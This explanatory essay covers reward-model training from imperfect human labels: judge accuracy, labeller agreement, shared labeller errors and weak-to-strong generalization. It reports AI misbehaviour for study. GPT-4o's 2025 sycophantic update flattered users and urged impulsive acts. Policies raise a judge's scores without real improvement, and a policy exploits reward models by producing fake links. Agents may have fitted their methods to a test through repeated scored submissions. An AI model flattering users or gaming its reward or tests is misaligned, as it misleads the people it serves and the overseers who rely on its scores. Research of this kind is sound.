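A capable chat model can judge responses from a prompt alone. According to *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026), a system called Atom-Searcher uses an untrained 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to score each step an agent takes. ("Untrained" here means without further training as a judge.)

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that size helps models that write out their judgements, up to a point. On RewardBench, Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 70.4 with 8 billion parameters, 84.0 with 70 billion and 84.1 with 405 billion. The older Skywork scalar model, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, scored 92.5. GPT-4o averaged 77.7 over three benchmarks, almost the same as that Skywork model. GPT-4o did best on RMB, where GPT-4 supplied many of the labels, so some of its score may reflect preferences similar to GPT-4's.

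Untrained judges may also do badly because nobody has told them which standard to apply. On the agreement scale from 0 to 100, Qwen3 14B scored 41.7 when Liu, Yu and colleagues asked it for grades without reasoning. Giving the model criteria written by the gold evaluator raised its score to 60.9. Training it on the gold evaluator's grades instead, without any criteria, raised its score to 87.8. Much of the gain from training therefore probably comes from learning one evaluator's standards rather than from becoming a better judge in general.

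Untrained judges were mostly worse than trained ones for training policies. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies with an untrained Qwen3 4B reasoning judge, the judge's scores for them rose quickly, but they showed only limited improvement under the gold evaluator. Raychev and colleagues separately compared trained and untrained judges with 4 billion parameters. Without reasoning, policies peaked at 476 with the untrained judge and 961 with the trained one; with reasoning, the peaks were 542 and 803. By step 460, however, the trained reasoning judge's policy had fallen to 501, while the untrained reasoning judge's policy was still at 542.

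## What can a capable reward model learn from fallible labellers?

A reward model trained on human comparisons learns from labels that people often disagree about. If the labellers' mistakes are random, a capable model can average them out and judge better than any one labeller. But the model will also learn any mistake that most labellers share, and a more capable model may learn it more thoroughly.

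### How often people agree

The agreement rates that teams publish look similar but measure different things:

| Data | Who judged the same pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Two labellers who produced training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Two labellers hired separately, without a screening test | 77.3% |
| Reddit summaries | Two labellers | 72% |
| Reddit summaries | A labeller and a researcher | 77% |
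| Anthropic's chat data | A crowdworker and a researcher | about 63% |

Agreement between labellers measures how consistently the group chooses, and agreement with researchers measures whether labellers apply the researchers' intended standard, but neither measures whether the chosen response is better.

The rates also depend on which pairs people judge. The 77% for Reddit summaries comes from one relatively well-studied set of pairs, and Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73% for the training data as a whole. InstructGPT's unscreened labellers agreed with one another more often than the screened ones did, but that may be because they had easier pairs, not because they were better at the job.

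Some disagreement arises because one person noticed something another missed. Working separately, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty. When they discussed the comparisons first, they agreed on about 95%, although some of that increase may have come from people deferring to their colleagues.

### The highest accuracy a reward model can reach

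Labeller agreement limits a reward model's accuracy on single labels, as with the summary comparisons, but the exact limit depends on how doubt is spread across the pairs. For a given pair, let p be the share of labellers who would choose the more popular response, and write p = (1 + m)/2, so that m runs from 0 (an even split) to 1 (unanimity). Two labellers picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals (1 + m²)/2. A perfect predictor of the majority view matches a single label with probability p, or (1 + m)/2. Averaging over all pairs gives

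agreement = (1 + mean of m²)/2,

best possible accuracy = (1 + mean of m)/2.

InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6% implies that the mean of m² is 0.452. Because m lies between 0 and 1, its mean is between 0.452 and √0.452, or 0.672. The best possible accuracy is therefore between 72.6% and 83.6%. It is 72.6% if labellers are unanimous on 45% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, and 83.6% if they disagree to the same degree on every pair.

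This calculation assumes that labellers choose independently, that the test labels come from the same pool of people as the training labels and cover similar pairs, and that the reward model's input doesn't include who labelled each pair.

In Stiennon and colleagues' data, on pairs that several people had labelled, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. If researchers chose like any other labeller, the majority would agree with them 78% of the time if every pair were equally doubtful, and 72% if every pair were either unanimous or a coin toss. The observed 77% is close to the first prediction, so for summaries, at least, the ceiling is probably near the top of its range.

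Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted 72.4% (±0.4) of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a labeller's choice about as well as a second labeller would. The models could still have been up to 11 points below the highest accuracy possible given how often labellers disagreed. Their accuracy fell to 69.6% (±0.9) on labellers left out of training, which suggests that a little of what they had learned was specific to the labellers who trained them.

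### Errors that average out

A reward model learns from many similar pairs, so it can average out random errors without several labels for each pair. For this reason, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, choosing more comparisons over more reliable ones. Their attempts to clean the data generally lowered the reward model's accuracy. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth keeping, and leaving out the workers who agreed least with others didn't help.

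Bai and colleagues found signs that a reward model can become more reliable than its labellers. On about 320 test pairs, their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had been trained only on the crowdworkers' choices. Their reward models also scored 86% on the hand-written test that included the misleading answer about presidential elections, compared with an average of 75% for people in another team's study.

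The evidence is limited because Anthropic researchers wrote the test and decided which answers were right. The reward models made three confident mistakes, all in favour of polished but misleading answers, and a hurried labeller might make the same ones.

### Errors that labellers share

Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken links, even though Bai and colleagues had told them that lying isn't helpful. Suppose that 70% of people prefer an answer with a link over the same answer without one, and that nobody clicks the link. Labellers then prefer real and fake links equally often, so their labels don't train a reward model to score the two differently, even if it can tell them apart.

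Now suppose that 20% of labellers click links and always reject fake ones. The answer with the fake link then wins 56% of its comparisons instead of 70%. A reward model that can recognise fake links will learn to score them below real ones, even though 80% of its labellers never checked. A less capable model that can't tell them apart will give both the same score. This is the strongest argument for building a reward model from a capable starting model, because it can use information that only a minority of labellers supply.

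However, labellers in this example still prefer the fake link to no link 56% of the time, so the reward model scores the fake link higher. It would score the fake link lower only if more than about 29% of labellers checked. A reward model that perfectly predicts the majority makes the labellers' mistake every time, and a policy trained against it will produce fake links wherever it can.

Length bias seems to work in a similar way. When people edited summaries to improve them, Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the improved version almost as often as people did. But when the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%. (Another way of counting the edits put the model's figure at 66%.) Shortening edits might be smaller improvements, which could lower both figures but wouldn't explain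 why the model's fell so much further.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o rollback

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is a harder case because the people giving the feedback are the ones being flattered. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

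The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, but invented numbers can show the effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 1.0 higher on user ratings. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.9 and user ratings 0.1, the frank answer scores 0.35 higher overall. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher. The update included several changes, some of them to the model's memory of users, so OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

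OpenAI's checks before release mostly missed the problem. Results on its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small trial with users also looked good, which is unsurprising because it relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

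OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, promised changes to training and to the model's system prompt. It also noted that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. That is true, but sycophancy is a separate problem, because a sycophantic model can please nearly everyone and still serve them badly.

### When labellers can't tell the difference

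Labellers can also fail to see the difference between a good answer and a better one. Askell and colleagues had contractors chat with pairs of prompted models of different sizes and choose the more helpful and honest response, collecting about 6,000 comparisons. The models' Elo ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, but barely changed from 13 billion to 52 billion.

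Askell and colleagues didn't believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the contractors' training, which consisted only of simple instructions, and their implicit incentive to finish quickly. This explanation is plausible but untested. The contractors also chose what to ask, and if they mostly asked for things the 13-billion-parameter model already did well, even careful experts would have found little difference between the two models.

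When labels are close to coin tosses, comparisons would teach a reward model very little about what makes the larger model's answers better, because the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the two scores are about equal. More labels from the same people would still favour near-equal scores.

### Expert labellers

One remedy is to hire labellers who know more or have more time to check. The GPT-4o testers noticed something that the user trial did not reveal, and the two researchers reached 95% agreement after careful discussion. In Liu, Zeng and colleagues' Skywork project, annotators who used search engines and ran code improved reward models far more than annotators who saw only the conversation.

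But improving labels in one respect may not fix the error that matters. None of OpenAI's testers explicitly identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. InstructGPT's screening test didn't produce labellers who agreed more with one another, and removing Stiennon and colleagues' least consistent workers didn't improve the reward model. Those results make sense if the people removed mostly made random mistakes, which the model could already average out. Expertise should matter most where ordinary labellers are consistently wrong, which neither study measured.

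Cost is the other obstacle, as the thousands of hours of labelling for Reddit summaries showed.

### Labellers with help from a model

A language model can also help a person judge, for example by pointing out possible mistakes or breaking a question into smaller ones, while the person still makes the decision. This should work best when a mistake is hard to find but easy to confirm. A reader might never notice that an explanation of the sky's colour had its wavelengths reversed, but might agree at once when someone pointed it out.

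Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, with a small language model in place of the person. They used reinforcement learning to train a stronger model to write critiques that would help the small one judge. Two researchers spent seven days tuning this method and three other existing ones on chat comparisons. The best of the four closed only 23% of the gap between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy the stronger model could reach with the original labels.

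That is discouraging, but the small model had only half a billion parameters and may not have understood the critiques. People could do better with good critiques, or be misled by persuasive ones.

### AI feedback from written principles

Developers can also replace the labeller with a language model that follows written principles. The best-known example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022). A model uses a principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response, to pick between two answers, and its choices are used to train a reward model. People can read and debate the principles, which they can't do with the habits of 40 contractors, and fatigue and haste don't affect the model's choices.

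However, this doesn't remove shared errors. A judge model that always gives the same verdict on the same pair agrees with itself 100% of the time, so the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy on those labels rises to 100%, even though the labels are no more correct. The reward model can still learn any mistake the judge makes consistently.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to train reward models on weak labels, including a related method called SEAM. In SEAM, a strong model writes reasons based on principles, and a weak model uses them to choose between responses. With Llama models and prompts from HelpSteer3, a set of chat comparisons, the resulting reward model was 10.0 and 6.3 points more accurate than its weak teacher on two other datasets, but 15.7 points less accurate on HelpSteer3 itself.

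The principles may have captured something general but lost the particular preferences of HelpSteer3's labellers. But over all the settings tested, SEAM did worse than simple training on weak labels, on both the original datasets and new ones. The weak model made the final choice, so the results don't show what a strong judge would do with the same principles.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

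Research on weak-to-strong generalization most directly tests whether a capable model can surpass its teacher. A strong pretrained model may already have learned what makes an answer good, so imperfect labels only have to indicate which knowledge to use.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by replacing the human with a small model. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much stronger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same strong model on correct labels. They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

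(student − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct labels − weak teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on correct labels is right 70% of the time, and the student is right 61% of the time, the student has recovered 10% of the gap between the teacher and the strong model.

Student models almost always outperformed the weaker teacher models that labelled their training data. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap between their teacher's performance and what they achieved when trained on ground-truth labels. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of that gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was nearly as large as the student.

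Several findings suggest why reward modelling did so badly. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell within a single pass through the data, as it began to fit the teacher's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct labels. Training through a chain of intermediate model sizes had helped with chess puzzles but made no difference to reward modelling.

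Burns and colleagues got a larger improvement by first training the student to predict the text of the prompts and responses, ignoring which responses people had preferred. This added 10 to 20 percentage points, perhaps because it made the qualities of chat answers more prominent in the model's representations. Combined with ideal stopping, it raised the total to 30–40%. Some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the student may also have learned from better answers than its teacher could write.

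The "correct" labels in this experiment were human comparisons. If the student had recognised a fake link that the labellers missed, the test would have counted that as an error. The experiment therefore measures whether a strong model can recover human judgement from a weaker model's labels, not whether it can improve on that judgement.

### Would a strong model copy people's mistakes?

Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did. This seems to contradict the idea that a more capable reward model learns shared errors more faithfully, but the reason may be that a small model's mistakes are hard for a larger one to imitate. Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes are probably easier to imitate, because pretraining on human text teaches a model a lot about what people think and say. Their results could therefore overstate how well training on human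 labels would work.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) explains mathematically why disagreeing with the teacher is useful. It proves that, in regression, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the student's error in fitting the teacher's labels. If the teacher's squared error is 0.30 and the student's squared error against the teacher's labels is 0.10, the student's true squared error is at most 0.20. The theorem does not guarantee any improvement for a student that fits the labels perfectly.

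*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to a loss based on KL divergence. For classification, it derives limits that depend on how accurate and well calibrated the teacher is. It also concludes that training too hard on weak labels can damage the student, which fits the decline that Burns and colleagues saw within one pass over the data.

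### Later results with reward models

Le and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training on six public preference datasets. The Llama teachers had 1 billion parameters, the Qwen teachers had 1.7 billion, and the students had 8 billion. With simple training, the students beat their teachers on the original dataset in nine of twelve settings. The Llama students recovered between 32% and 146% of the gap, far more than in the OpenAI experiments. But the gaps were only about 2 to 5 points, so a small change in accuracy could produce a large percentage.

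The results were worse on other datasets. Averaged over all settings, simple training was 1.0 point less accurate than a strong model trained on the original labels when the test came from the same dataset, and 6.4 points less accurate when it came from a different one. Weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points. The rest remained even with the original labels, so learning one group's preferences was a bigger limitation than learning from a weak teacher. But the datasets also differ in prompts and response styles, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

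Le and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, reduced the problem by penalising changes to the starting model's hidden states during training. It lowered the average shortfall on other datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points and eliminated it on the original ones. This suggests that training on weak labels can overwrite knowledge the starting model already had. Even with ANCHOR, one Qwen student did worse than its teacher on a new dataset.

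Wen and colleagues' own methods recovered 23% of the gap on chat comparisons. They then automated the search for methods by giving the problem to nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on code. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so they may have fitted their methods partly to the test.

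One of the agents' methods shows how a strong model can correct its teacher. It estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on each kind of example, then combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, and the teacher, which is wrong 40% of the time on such questions, chooses B. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

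(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%.

The label still favours A after correction, and the student trains on the corrected label instead of the teacher's choice. On the chat data, this method recovered 78% of the gap.

When Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's preference data, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. They had the model choose between A and B in a single token, and suspect that letting it reason first would have drawn on more of its knowledge.
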